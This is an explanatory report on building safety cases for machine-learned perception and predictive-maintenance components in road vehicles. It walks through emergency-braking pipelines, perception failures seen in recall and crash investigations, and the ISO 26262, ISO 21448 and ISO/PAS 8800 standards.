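# Safety cases for learned components in driver assistance and predictive maintenance of road vehicles

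## What do learned components do in a car, and what is a safety case?

Modern cars contain learned components, which are software whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. For example, engineers collect camera images in which people have marked every pedestrian, then fit a mathematical model to them until its outputs agree with the marks. Cars use learned components in two fields that have little in common. Driver assistance systems warn, brake, steer or control speed while a human driver stays responsible. Predictive maintenance means detecting faults as they develop, estimating the time left before a part fails, and acting before it does.

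Mistakes in driver assistance or predictive maintenance can hurt someone, so a manufacturer must show that the software is reliable enough to sell. It usually does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Engineers used safety cases long before machine learning, but learned components make the method somewhat harder to apply. Following individual decisions through the car helps show where the difficulties arise.

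### From sensor to brake

Automatic emergency braking is the clearest example. The European Union has required it in newly registered cars since July 2024, according to *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025). *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes every step in developing SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes when a pedestrian stands in the path of a car travelling at 70 km/h on a country road. SMIRK is a demonstrator and runs only in a simulator.

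The radar detects an object and measures its distance and relative speed. Distance divided by closing speed gives the time to collision, the seconds left before impact if neither the car nor the object changes speed or direction. When this drops below four seconds (about 78 metres in this example), SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a learned detector. The detector divides the image into a grid, computes candidate boxes for each cell, each with a confidence score and a class such as "pedestrian", and discards redundant boxes. If a pedestrian remains, a second learned model checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. SMIRK sends the brake command only if the detection passes these checks.

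A single image does not show movement, so most systems also need a tracker, which links detections from one moment to the next. The emergency-braking monitor in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) groups the points measured by a laser scanner into objects, matches each object with its counterpart in the next scan, keeps a stable identifier for it and estimates its motion. Tracking also filters out noise. In *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026) fitted a golf cart with radar, a camera and a brake actuator. Their software accepts a radar track only after three consecutive updates, which removes most ghost returns, although each extra confirmation adds a short delay.

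The next stage predicts paths. In the simplified system that Betschinske and Peters built for their research, a formula extends the current motion of every road user five seconds ahead; other systems use a learned model for this. If the predicted paths of the car and a pedestrian touch for more than 0.3 seconds, the decision stage compares the time to collision with two thresholds taken from an early commercial system of 2009. The car brakes moderately below 1.6 seconds and as hard as it can below 0.6 seconds. At 70 km/h, those thresholds correspond to 31 and 12 metres. No car can stop from that speed in 12 metres, so braking that late only makes the impact less severe.

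The thresholds and the brake command are ordinary code. The detector is usually learned, and its errors affect the later steps. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, traces this for a traffic-sign detector whose output feeds a database of tracked objects. A detector error can leave an object out of the database, add one that does not exist, or put a real one in the wrong place. For example, a car that assigns an exit-lane sign to its own lane may brake abruptly on a motorway.

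### From sensor history to workshop

A maintenance prediction starts from months of records. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes the usual process for a truck fleet. Sensors send readings over the vehicle's internal data network to a unit with a mobile connection, which forwards them to a central store. A learned model there estimates a part's remaining useful life (RUL), the time until it no longer performs within its specification. When the model finds signs of imminent failure, the fleet manager receives an alert.

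*SCANIA Component X dataset* (Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) documents one such set of records, released by the truck maker Scania. The set covers a single engine part whose identity the company keeps secret. Each truck has eight running counters and six histograms that build up over its life. A histogram might show how many kilometres the truck drove in each of four temperature ranges. Workshop records show that 2,272 of the 23,550 trucks in the training portion had the part repaired or replaced during the study. For the rest, nobody knows when the part would have failed.

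Dimidov and colleagues trained models on these data to sort trucks into five classes by closeness to failure. Their selected model correctly put 51 of the 60 most urgent test trucks in the most urgent class, but it also put 2,928 of the 4,903 healthy trucks there. The scoring table, drawn up by Scania's experts, penalizes missed failures far more than false alarms, with 500 points for passing an almost-failed truck as healthy and at most 10 for a needless workshop check. The model received 37,733 penalty points, about a quarter fewer than the 49,671 it would have received for calling every truck urgent. The researchers concede that so many false alarms turn the policy back into something like routine preventive maintenance.

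Services for private cars are often simpler. According to *Our Cars Can Talk* (2025), most connected maintenance services only read the car's fault codes and notify the user when one appears. GM TechLink's *Proactive Alerts*, written for General Motors technicians, describes a company service that goes further. The car transmits data on its battery, cables and starter motor in each ignition cycle. "Special algorithms" outside the vehicle look for declining performance, and the owner gets an email, a text message or an alert in the car. For one of the five alerts, a shorted battery cell, the technician replaces the battery without any diagnosis. BMW's Mini brand began a similar service in 2025. Thelen's *Proactive Care* calls it "data- and AI-driven" but does not describe the method.

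The two chains differ most in who can notice a mistake, and when. A braking error unfolds within seconds, and the driver may see the pedestrian and brake when the car does not. A maintenance error can go unnoticed for weeks. The owner sees nothing until a warning appears, and GM TechLink cautions technicians that a correct warning may come before the driver has felt any symptom, so the owner has little to check it against. Feedback is also poor. Kharazian and colleagues count every repaired or replaced part as a failure, so a part replaced as a precaution is recorded as if it had broken.

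### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

How many errors a driver can be expected to catch depends on how much of the driving the car does. *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering association SAE International, defines the six levels of automation that the industry uses. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving. At Level 1 the car either steers or controls speed for sustained periods, and at Level 2 it does both while the driver supervises. From Level 3 to Level 5 the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged. The levels assign roles and do not measure performance, so SAE still counts a person who stops watching the road with cruise control on as the driver.

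Sources classify emergency braking differently. SAE International leaves it outside the taxonomy because it acts only for a moment, Choi's *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation* lists it under Level 0, and Borg and colleagues call SMIRK Level 1. The difference matters little here, since a human drives in all three cases. Driver assistance therefore includes Levels 0 to 2. At the upper end, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) applies to systems that steer and control speed together. It states that responsibility remains with the driver and that such systems "are not designed to handle each and every situation".

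A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its makers designed it. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately tiny: single-lane asphalt roads with clear markings among open green fields, a top speed of 70 km/h, clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, clean sensors, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who keeps a constant speed and direction. Every statement about SMIRK's safety applies only to those conditions.

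### Hazards, risk and the two kinds of error

A hazard is a condition or behaviour of the system that could lead to harm. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. Car engineers also consider controllability, the chance that the driver or someone else can still avoid the harm once the hazard has arisen. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for SMIRK. The first is that the car fails to detect a pedestrian. The result may well be fatal, but controllability is high because the driver can brake. The second is ghost braking, where the car brakes for no reason and a following car may run into it. This can also be fatal, and controllability is very low because the driver has no time to counteract the braking.

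These hazards come from two perception errors. In a missed detection, the system fails to report an object that is there, and in a false detection it reports one that is not. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. The golf-cart system of Akula and colleagues shows this trade-off, although its camera check is a hand-written rule rather than a learned component. The rule confirms a radar target if enough pixels in that part of the image lie on edges. On 317 image patches labelled by one of the researchers, a low threshold missed 1 of 159 obstacles and wrongly confirmed 80 of 158 empty patches. A higher threshold cut the false confirmations to 24 but missed 29 obstacles. The researchers kept the low threshold, and the cart then braked in all 33 staged emergencies, but also in all three trials where the object stood safely to one side.

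A learned detector has a similar threshold, applied to its confidence score, and choosing it is a safety decision. The choice isn't obvious for driver assistance. Missing a pedestrian is worse than braking for a false detection, but the driver can often react in time to a pedestrian the system missed, whereas nobody in the car can undo a sudden stop at speed.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case has three kinds of ingredient. A claim states something about the system that could be false. Evidence consists of test results, analyses and records. The argument explains why the evidence, if sound, supports the claim. A five-line case for automatic braking, built on the targets that Borg and colleagues set for SMIRK, could read as follows:

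1. Claim: within its ODD, the car brakes automatically if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
2. Argument: the claim can fail through a missed pedestrian or through ghost braking, so it is enough to show that both are sufficiently rare.
3. Evidence on missed pedestrians: on test images kept out of training, the detector misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
4. Evidence on ghost braking: on such images, it reports no more than one false pedestrian per thousand images.
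5. Evidence on the whole system: in simulated drives, the car brakes for pedestrians and ignores cones, boxes and other objects.

A critic can now attack particular lines, such as the 7% miss rate in line 3. That rate applies to single images, and SMIRK's camera delivers ten a second, so a pedestrian missed in one image may be detected in the next. If misses were independent, the detector would miss the same pedestrian in five consecutive images about twice in a million cases. They are not independent, because the same person in the same coat and light looks nearly the same in each image, so a detector that fails once is likely to fail again. Borg and colleagues therefore also required that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the detector miss a pedestrian in at most one image.

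Line 1 also has a weakness, because the word "imminent" can be interpreted in different ways. Betschinske and Peters found three competing accounts of when emergency braking is required: when the user would expect it, when some measure of danger passes a limit, or when a collision would otherwise be inevitable. None of them settles every case, and test engineers often judge recorded braking events by eye. Two teams could therefore classify the same events differently and calculate different error rates for the same car.

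The full safety case for SMIRK's learned component has 34 separate items, even though the system handles only one pedestrian and no traffic. Its developers still warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The case covers only simulation, so it doesn't support any claims about SMIRK's safety in the real world.

### Why learned components resist ordinary assurance

Conventional software assurance begins with a written requirement, such as "brake fully when the time to collision falls below 0.6 seconds". A reviewer can find the line of code that does this, and a tester can try 0.59 and 0.61 seconds. ISO 26262, the car industry's established standard for hazards from malfunctioning electronics, was developed around software of this kind. Borg and colleagues consider the standard no longer sufficient by itself for the next generation of driver assistance. The newer ISO/PAS 8800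 directly addresses AI in road vehicles.

Nobody has a comparable requirement for "pedestrian". The SMIRK specification requires the detector to find pedestrians of any size or appearance in any upright pose, which leaves out anyone sitting or lying on the road. It leaves open whether the detector must find a person in a wheelchair or one half hidden behind a pushchair, and a more detailed specification would still have gaps. In practice, the training data define what the detector treats as a pedestrian. SMIRK's data contain eight simulated figures, and every child is a boy and every road worker is a man. Hawkins therefore treats rules about data as another form of safety requirement, including the rule that a labeller's box must enclose a whole traffic sign even where something covers part of it.

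Code review does not help much either. The program that runs a detector is readable, but the detector's behaviour depends on millions of fitted numbers, and no reviewer can identify the ones that make it overlook a child in a dark coat. The edge-counting rule of Akula and colleagues was readable but still unreliable in the evening, when only 27% of its confirmations were correct, compared with about 77% in daytime. Because the rule was readable, the researchers could trace the errors to extra edges from street lights and reflections. An engineer can repair such a rule and see exactly what the repair changes. Engineers usually repair a learned detector by retraining it, which can alter its behaviour on images unrelated to the fault.

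That leaves testing, which measures accuracy only on the data used. The evening figures show that any program that interprets the open road has this problem, whether or not it is learned. Learning makes it worse because there is no written rule from which to work out when the software will stop being accurate. In Hawkins's example, a sign detector for British roads is trained on some 52,000 images from Germany. The developers have to remove signs that do not exist in Britain and add artificial rain because the collection contains too little of it. Borg and colleagues found that simulated data are weakest as a source of negative examples, the things a detector should not mistake for a person, and a landscape of empty green fields contains few of those.

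Maintenance models have the same problem over a longer period. Rough roads, heat, stop-and-go traffic and aggressive driving all affect how fast parts wear, and *AI-Driven Predictive Maintenance with Environmental Context Integration for Connected Vehicles* (2026) warns that a model without information about these conditions will misjudge remaining life wherever they differ from its training data. Dimidov and colleagues expect to retrain their model periodically as the fleet and its use change. Maintenance can also corrupt the input data. Kharazian and colleagues report that updating a truck engine's control software sometimes resets the counters, so a worn part's record restarts from zero unless someone corrects it.

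## How do learned perception and prediction fail on the road?

Errors can arise at every step from sensing to braking. The software can miss an object, report one that does not exist, misjudge what or where it is, lose track of it, predict the wrong path for it, or respond wrongly to a signal or lane marking. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, publishes its defect investigations and manufacturers' recall reports. Several of the clearest cases involve robotaxis (driverless taxis), whose operators own the cars and can study the logs after a collision. An error that a private driver corrects may leave no public record. Robotaxi cases help explain how an error arises, but they don't show how often the same error would hurt someone in a car supervised by a driver.

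### Missed objects

A detector misses an object when the object's confidence score falls below the threshold. The score can drop when a person is far away and covers only a few pixels, when a parked van hides someone's legs, or when a crouching worker resembles little in the training data. A detector can also miss someone when two people walk close together, because their boxes overlap and the step that removes duplicate boxes can delete one of them.

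The hazard is that the car does not brake for an object, or steers into it. If a car's camera delivers ten images a second, the car travels about two metres between images at 70 km/h, so missing a pedestrian in one image makes little difference. If the system misses the same pedestrian for two seconds, the car travels 39 metres in that time.

Some objects go undetected because nobody designed the system to detect them. *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a fatal 2018 crash in Mountain View, California. A Tesla that was steering itself left its lane and hit a crash attenuator, the crushable barrier in front of a concrete divider. Its collision-avoidance systems did not detect the attenuator, and Tesla had not designed them to. More tests with cars and pedestrians would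 not have revealed this gap. Glare, fog and dust can also hide objects from a camera, and the car may not recognise that its sensing has degraded.

### False objects

A detector can misidentify something harmless, such as a shadow or a picture of a person on a van, as an object it was trained to find. The vehicle may then brake for an obstacle that isn't there (ghost braking).

The largest public file on needless braking concerns the 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y. NHTSA opened its inquiry in February 2022 after repeated complaints that cars slowed suddenly under adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance to the vehicle ahead. The opening document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), put the number of cars at about 416,000, and the figure had risen to 695,000 by the time the inquiry closed. The closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation*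 (2026), counts about 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates, nearly all from Tesla's records.

Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at motorway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. Those figures range from gentle braking, at about 1.5 m/s², to about 9 m/s², which is close to the hardest stop a car can make. Many incidents happened in sunshine on roads with shadows across them. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

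The closing document is dated 29 June 2026, and Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported the decision on 2 July. NHTSA said it closed the inquiry because it had identified no collisions, the cars had stayed in their lanes, and the gap to the vehicle behind had not shrunk enough to cause a crash. It also cited Tesla's software updates of February and March 2022, which addressed the braking, and a fall in reports to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency concluded that the demonstrated hazard was low, but added that closing the inquiry did not rule out a safety defect.

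The fall in reports probably reflects fewer incidents, but publicity also affected the count. NHTSA observes that complaints rose around a recall, the opening of the inquiry and media coverage. The document does not establish a cause, but it notes that some of Tesla's data fitted the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. That would be consistent with a camera-based detector mistaking shadows for obstacles without radar to check it.

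The developers of SMIRK, the demonstration braking system, rated ghost braking as almost uncontrollable. The thousands of incidents in the Tesla file led to no known crash, but they were mostly brief, partial slowdowns that drivers could cancel. NHTSA also treated automatic emergency braking as a separate system, so the file offers little reassurance about a false emergency stop.

### Wrong class or position

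A detector can find an object and still assign it the wrong class. This error matters because later stages use the class to decide whether the car should avoid the object and to predict how the object will move.

In May 2024 a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix, Arizona, pulled over at low speed in an alley and hit a wooden utility pole, injuring no one. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), filed that June for 672 vehicles, explains that the perception system had given the pole a low "damage score". The report does not define this term, but it presumably means an estimate of the harm a collision would cause. The crash also required the pole to be in the car's intended path, with no hard road edge around it on the map and no other object nearby that the car would avoid. Waymo corrected the software and the map.

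Wrong labels can also lead a car to avoid something it should wait behind or pass normally. Zoox, another robotaxi company, found 62 cases between August and December 2025 in which its cars crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near an intersection. Some stopped in front of the oncoming lane, but none crashed. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), filed in December for 332 vehicles, lists mislabelled double-parked vehicles as one of several causes.

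Errors of position are easiest to understand for a single camera. On a flat road, software can estimate distance from how far below the horizon an object touches the ground:

distance = camera height × focal length in pixels ÷ pixels below the horizon

Suppose the camera sits 1.4 metres above the road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A pedestrian whose feet appear 28 pixels below the horizon is 50 metres away. If the detector draws the bottom of the box two pixels too high or too low, the estimated distance becomes 54 or 47 metres. At 100 metres, the same error gives 117 or 88 metres. A box that looks nearly perfect to a human reviewer can therefore produce a large distance error, and a slope in the road adds to it. Radar measures distance directly, which is one reason to combine it with a camera.

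People can also cause classification errors deliberately. Researchers have shown that small alterations to a road sign can change a detector's output while a human still reads the sign correctly. A safety case has to treat this partly as a security problem, because test data from ordinary roads will contain few altered signs.

### Lost tracks

If a tracker finds no matching detection for an object over several updates, it usually deletes the track. When the object reappears, the tracker may treat it as new and so have no past positions from which to calculate its speed or direction. The tracker can also swap the identities of two people who cross paths, assigning each the other's history.

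The 2018 death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, shows how serious the loss of tracking history can be. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk, when an automated Uber test car with a supervising operator on board hit her. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), the car's radar first detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software initially classed her as a vehicle. Streetsblog USA (2019) reports that the label then kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object.

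According to the NTSB report on the crash, the changing label mattered because Uber's software predicted an object's path from its recent positions and from a "goal" that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane generally had the goal of continuing along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, but the software could predict a crossing from their movement as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

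Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions, which would have shown her moving steadily across the road over several seconds. Smart Cities Dive reports that the system recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then withheld braking for one second while it checked the emergency.

A rough calculation shows that the delay left the car too little room to stop. At 45 mph, the top speed Uber allowed in these tests, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 29 metres to stop. At that speed, it is about 113 metres from the point of impact with 5.6 seconds left, 24 metres with 1.2 seconds left, and four metres after the one-second pause.

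The detector reported an object, so a test that counted only missed detections could have scored much of this sequence as a success. The fatal failure came from an unstable label combined with a rule that discarded the object's tracking history when the label changed. Uber later changed the software to keep that history. Separate tests of the classifier and the path predictor could miss such a fault because it lies in the connection between them.

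### Wrong predicted paths

Software can label an object correctly and track it steadily but still predict its movement wrongly. If the software assumes that a bus ahead will continue its current motion, and the bus instead brakes at 2 m/s², after three seconds the bus will be nine metres short of its predicted position. Learned predictors are trained on past traffic to predict such changes, but they can fail when a vehicle moves in a way that is rare in the training examples. The best public accounts of these failures come from robotaxi recalls and were written by the companies themselves.

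In March 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible coupling. The robotaxi was traveling at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report. It had detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software inferred that the front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. The software relied on this inference even though the visible rear section was already slowing, and the robotaxi braked too late. A software release in January had introduced the fault, and Cruise installed a correction on all 300 affected systems two days after the collision.

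In December 2023, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards. The pickup hung at an angle to the tow truck and stuck out into the robotaxi's lane, and the software predicted its motion wrongly. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup. Both contacts happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), filed in February for 444 vehicles, calls the configuration exceptionally rare. That may be true, but the second collision shows that rarity is a limited defence. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so each one that meets the same unusual object is exposed to the same mistake.

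An overconfident prediction led to a Zoox robotaxi collision in Las Vegas in April 2025. A passenger car crept out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), filed in May for 270 vehicles, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that such a car would continue into the lane. The robotaxi planned its path accordingly and could not respond in time when the car stopped. A planner has reason to slow down and leave room for two outcomes when the predictor assigns them similar probabilities, but it may leave no room for one that is assigned almost no probability. Developers therefore need to test whether outcomes assigned a 1% probability happen about once in a hundred times, as well as whether the most likely prediction is usually right.

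These collisions caused no reported injuries, and each company updated its software within weeks. The same mechanisms could cause errors in driver assistance that changes lanes or turns at junctions, because it also has to predict what other vehicles will do. The driver may catch the error, but only if the car's behaviour reveals it early enough.

### Wrong responses to signals and lanes

To respond correctly to a traffic light, the software has to find the light, read its colour, work out which lane it controls and choose the right action. Even if the detector reads every light correctly, the car may act on a green arrow meant for the neighbouring lane. The software must also match road arrows, lines and signs to the lanes they govern. Errors in either task can send the car into crossing or oncoming traffic.

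In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating such behaviour in an estimated 2,882,566 Teslas with Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's most extensive driver assistance system. Despite the system's name, Tesla describes it as Level 2, so the driver must supervise it at all times. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025), which opened the investigation, lists 58 reports, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. Some reports describe more than one kind of behaviour. The document divides the main allegations as follows.

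| Alleged behaviour | Owner complaints | Crash reports from the manufacturer | Media reports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Passing or misreading a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

In all six crash reports about red lights, the Tesla entered the intersection and collided with other motor vehicles. Four of those crashes caused injuries. Several incidents occurred at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which led NHTSA to think that the problem might be repeatable. Tesla has since taken action there, but this doesn't show that the software will handle other intersections with a similar layout.

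At least some of the cars apparently stopped at the red light and then drove on. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese news article, takes this as a sign that the fault lay in the decision and not in recognising the light. That is plausible, but the software could also have read the light correctly at first and misread it later, or switched to reading a light for another lane. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla in December, asks for data that could show which explanation is right. For each crash, Tesla must provide a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and includes how the software classified the signal, whether that classification was accurate and whether it conflicted with the map.

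A driver stopped at a red light has little reason to expect the car to move, and may need a moment to react if it does. NHTSA is therefore examining whether FSD gives drivers adequate warning of what it is about to do and enough time to intervene, which is a separate issue from whether the driver was paying attention.

By the December letter, the count had risen to 62 complaints, 14 manufacturer crash reports and four media reports, and the agency had included violations at railway crossings in its definition of the alleged defect. Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. NHTSA (2026) later moved the deadline for its answer about software changes to 13 April, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records another partial extension on 20 March. According to Sina, the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation,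 on 2 September 2026 and had not led to a recall.

The two Tesla inquiries show why the number of reports is a poor measure of danger. The braking file contains about 25,900 incidents and no known collision, while the much smaller traffic-signal file began with 14 crashes. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because manufacturers must report certain crashes but not every time a driver stops the car from running a red light. To calculate a failure rate from either file, investigators also need to know how far the cars drove with the system engaged, and they asked Tesla for those distances in the December letter.

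A car can also read a sign correctly but apply it wrongly. A school-zone speed limit, for instance, may apply only at certain hours. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) stems from a petition that alleges Tesla's robotaxis exceed these limits. NHTSA opened the file, which covers about 1,000 vehicles, in October to decide whether the allegation merits an investigation.

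### Causes that the failures share

Gaps in the training data contribute to several of these failures. Developers can collect millions of examples of ordinary cars and still have very few of cars facing backwards behind a tow truck. Adding examples after a collision helps with that configuration, but nobody has a complete list of other rare configurations.

Detectors can also miss some groups of people more often than others. Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight research detectors on real street images in *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024) and found that the proportion of children missed was about 20% higher than the proportion of adults missed. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern found lower accuracy for pedestrians with darker skin, and neither time of day nor partly hidden bodies explained the difference. These results do not measure the products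 in today's cars. A shortage of training examples may not be the only cause, since children are also smaller and cover fewer pixels.

An overall average can hide such differences. If a test set has 95 adults for every five children, a detector that misses 6% of the adults and 26% of the children has an overall miss rate of 7%, which would just meet SMIRK's target. A safety case needs separate results for each group, with enough people in each to make the figures meaningful.

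Label errors affect both training and testing. In training, a pedestrian the labeller overlooked trains the detector to treat that part of the image as background. In testing, if the detector misses a pedestrian the labeller also overlooked, the miss isn't counted. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians and labellers mark 970 of them. If the detector misses 68 of those 970, its measured miss rate is 7%. If it also misses 24 of the 30 unmarked pedestrians, its true miss rate is 9.2%. This is a realistic concern because labellers and detectors both tend to miss small, dark or partly hidden figures.

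Conditions also change after training. Road authorities repaint lanes, new vehicle shapes appear, and manufacturers alter the sensors, as Tesla did when it removed radar. A software update can also introduce a fault, as one did at Cruise. Test results from before such a change may no longer apply to the car on the road.

Finally, many errors persist from one image to the next, which makes long runs of misses far more common than if errors were independent. Suppose a detector misses 7% of pedestrians in single images, and after one miss the chance of another is 90%. The probability of five misses in a row is then 0.07 × 0.9⁴, or about 4.6%, compared with about two in a million if errors were independent. At ten images a second, the detector would miss roughly one pedestrian in 22 for half a second.

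## What do the engineering standards ask of a learned component?

Most of the failures described above happened in cars with nothing broken. A detector that misses a pedestrian for half a second may be running exactly as its developers built it. The car industry's established electronics standard, ISO 26262, covers only malfunctions, so it does not cover such a case. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has since published ISO 21448, for systems that can cause harm while working as built, and ISO/PAS 8800, for AI in road vehicles. Manufacturers follow these documents voluntarily unless a law or a customer's contract requires them.

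### ISO 26262 and its integrity levels

Work under ISO 26262 starts with the hazard analysis set out in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018). Engineers define the system, list how its malfunctions could hurt someone, and give each hazard three scores. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, measures how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0 (almost anyone could handle the situation) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

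A table converts the scores into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. If none of the scores is zero, the level depends only on their sum. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower totals, the company's ordinary quality management is enough.

Suppose a fault makes a car brake at 9 m/s² from 120 km/h on a busy motorway. A driver one second behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react will hit it while travelling about 49 km/h faster, which could kill someone, so severity is S3. Driving that fast with traffic close behind is common, so exposure is E4. Neither driver can do much in the time available, so controllability is C3. The three ratings add up to 10, which puts the hazard at level D.

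Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, also rated unintended deceleration D. They applied the standard to an ordinary braking system for NHTSA, drew up 201 driving situations, and gave each hazard the worst rating it received in any of them, as the standard requires.

The result depends heavily on assumptions about how people drive. If the following driver keeps a two-second gap and can brake equally hard, the cars don't collide, and an analyst might choose C2, which lowers the level to C. When Becker and colleagues assessed a different hazard, unintended acceleration, one analyst chose C2 and another chose C3 for the same high-speed situation, and they never reached a consensus. The strength of the braking also matters, because some manufacturers count deceleration as unintended only above a threshold such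 as 0.2 g (about 2 m/s²). Some of the Tesla slowdowns that NHTSA investigated were above that threshold and others were below it.

A higher level brings stricter requirements for design, review and testing. These apply to the computer that runs a learned detector and to the ordinary code around it. They help guard against, for example, a memory fault that corrupts the detector's fitted numbers. But ISO excludes "nominal performance", which is how well a system works when it has no fault. If a detector with no fault mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the car brakes just as dangerously as in the level D example, but there is no malfunction for engineers to prevent.

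### ISO 21448 and its four areas

ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality" (ISO, 2022), covers that case. Its central concept is the functional insufficiency, a shortfall in what a system can do even though nothing is broken. The shortfall may be in the specification, which in Tesla's case left out crash attenuators like the one in Mountain View. It may also be in performance, such as when a camera's range is too short in fog.

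A functional insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition, a circumstance on the road, activates it. In one of ISO's examples, an automatic braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, perhaps its position on a bend. Separating the two gives engineers two possible remedies, improving the detector or stopping the system from acting on such detections in places where the condition occurs.

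The standard sorts driving scenarios into four numbered areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: confirm by testing | Area 2: change or restrict the system |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: no harm, but no evidence either | Area 3: search for these scenarios |

Developers are meant to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. They search area 3 through analysis, varied simulations and long drives on real roads. Each hazardous scenario they find moves to area 2. They can then improve the sensors or software, restrict the conditions in which the function operates, or return control to the driver. If tests show that the remedy works, the scenario moves to area 1.

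The Waymo collisions with a backwards-towed pickup illustrate the sequence. Before December 2023, the scenario was presumably in area 3. The first collision moved it to area 2, and a successful software correction would move it to area 1. Retraining can move scenarios the other way, so developers need to repeat old tests after every change.

Developers cannot count the scenarios in area 3, because a scenario leaves the area once someone finds it, so they have to estimate the remaining risk indirectly. ISO 21448 requires them to choose an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk is tolerable, and a validation target, which states what test result would show that the system meets the criterion. ISO's examples are one accident per X kilometres for the criterion and no hazardous behaviour in Y hours of driving for the target. The standard gives no values for X and Y, so each manufacturer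 has to choose and defend its own. A criterion can also be a comparison instead of a rate. For unwanted steering by a lane-keeping system, ISO suggests a comparison with a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to handle.

ISO 21448 has no equivalent of levels A to D and contains little about how to train or test a model. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) listed the car industry's guidance on AI at the time as one annex to ISO 21448 and two unfinished ISO documents, one of which was ISO/PAS 8800.

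### The ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both older standards to AI. It relies on them for the hazard analysis and applies once engineers assign a safety requirement to a learned component. The stages below form a loop because developers may have to return to the data, or even to the requirement, after a poor test result.

A vehicle-level safety requirement might be that the car brakes for any pedestrian in its path. To turn this into something they can measure in a detector, developers have to define the range of inputs more precisely, decide which errors matter for safety, and choose metrics and thresholds. The limit on missed pedestrians should be stricter for those 30 metres ahead in the car's lane than for those on the far pavement.

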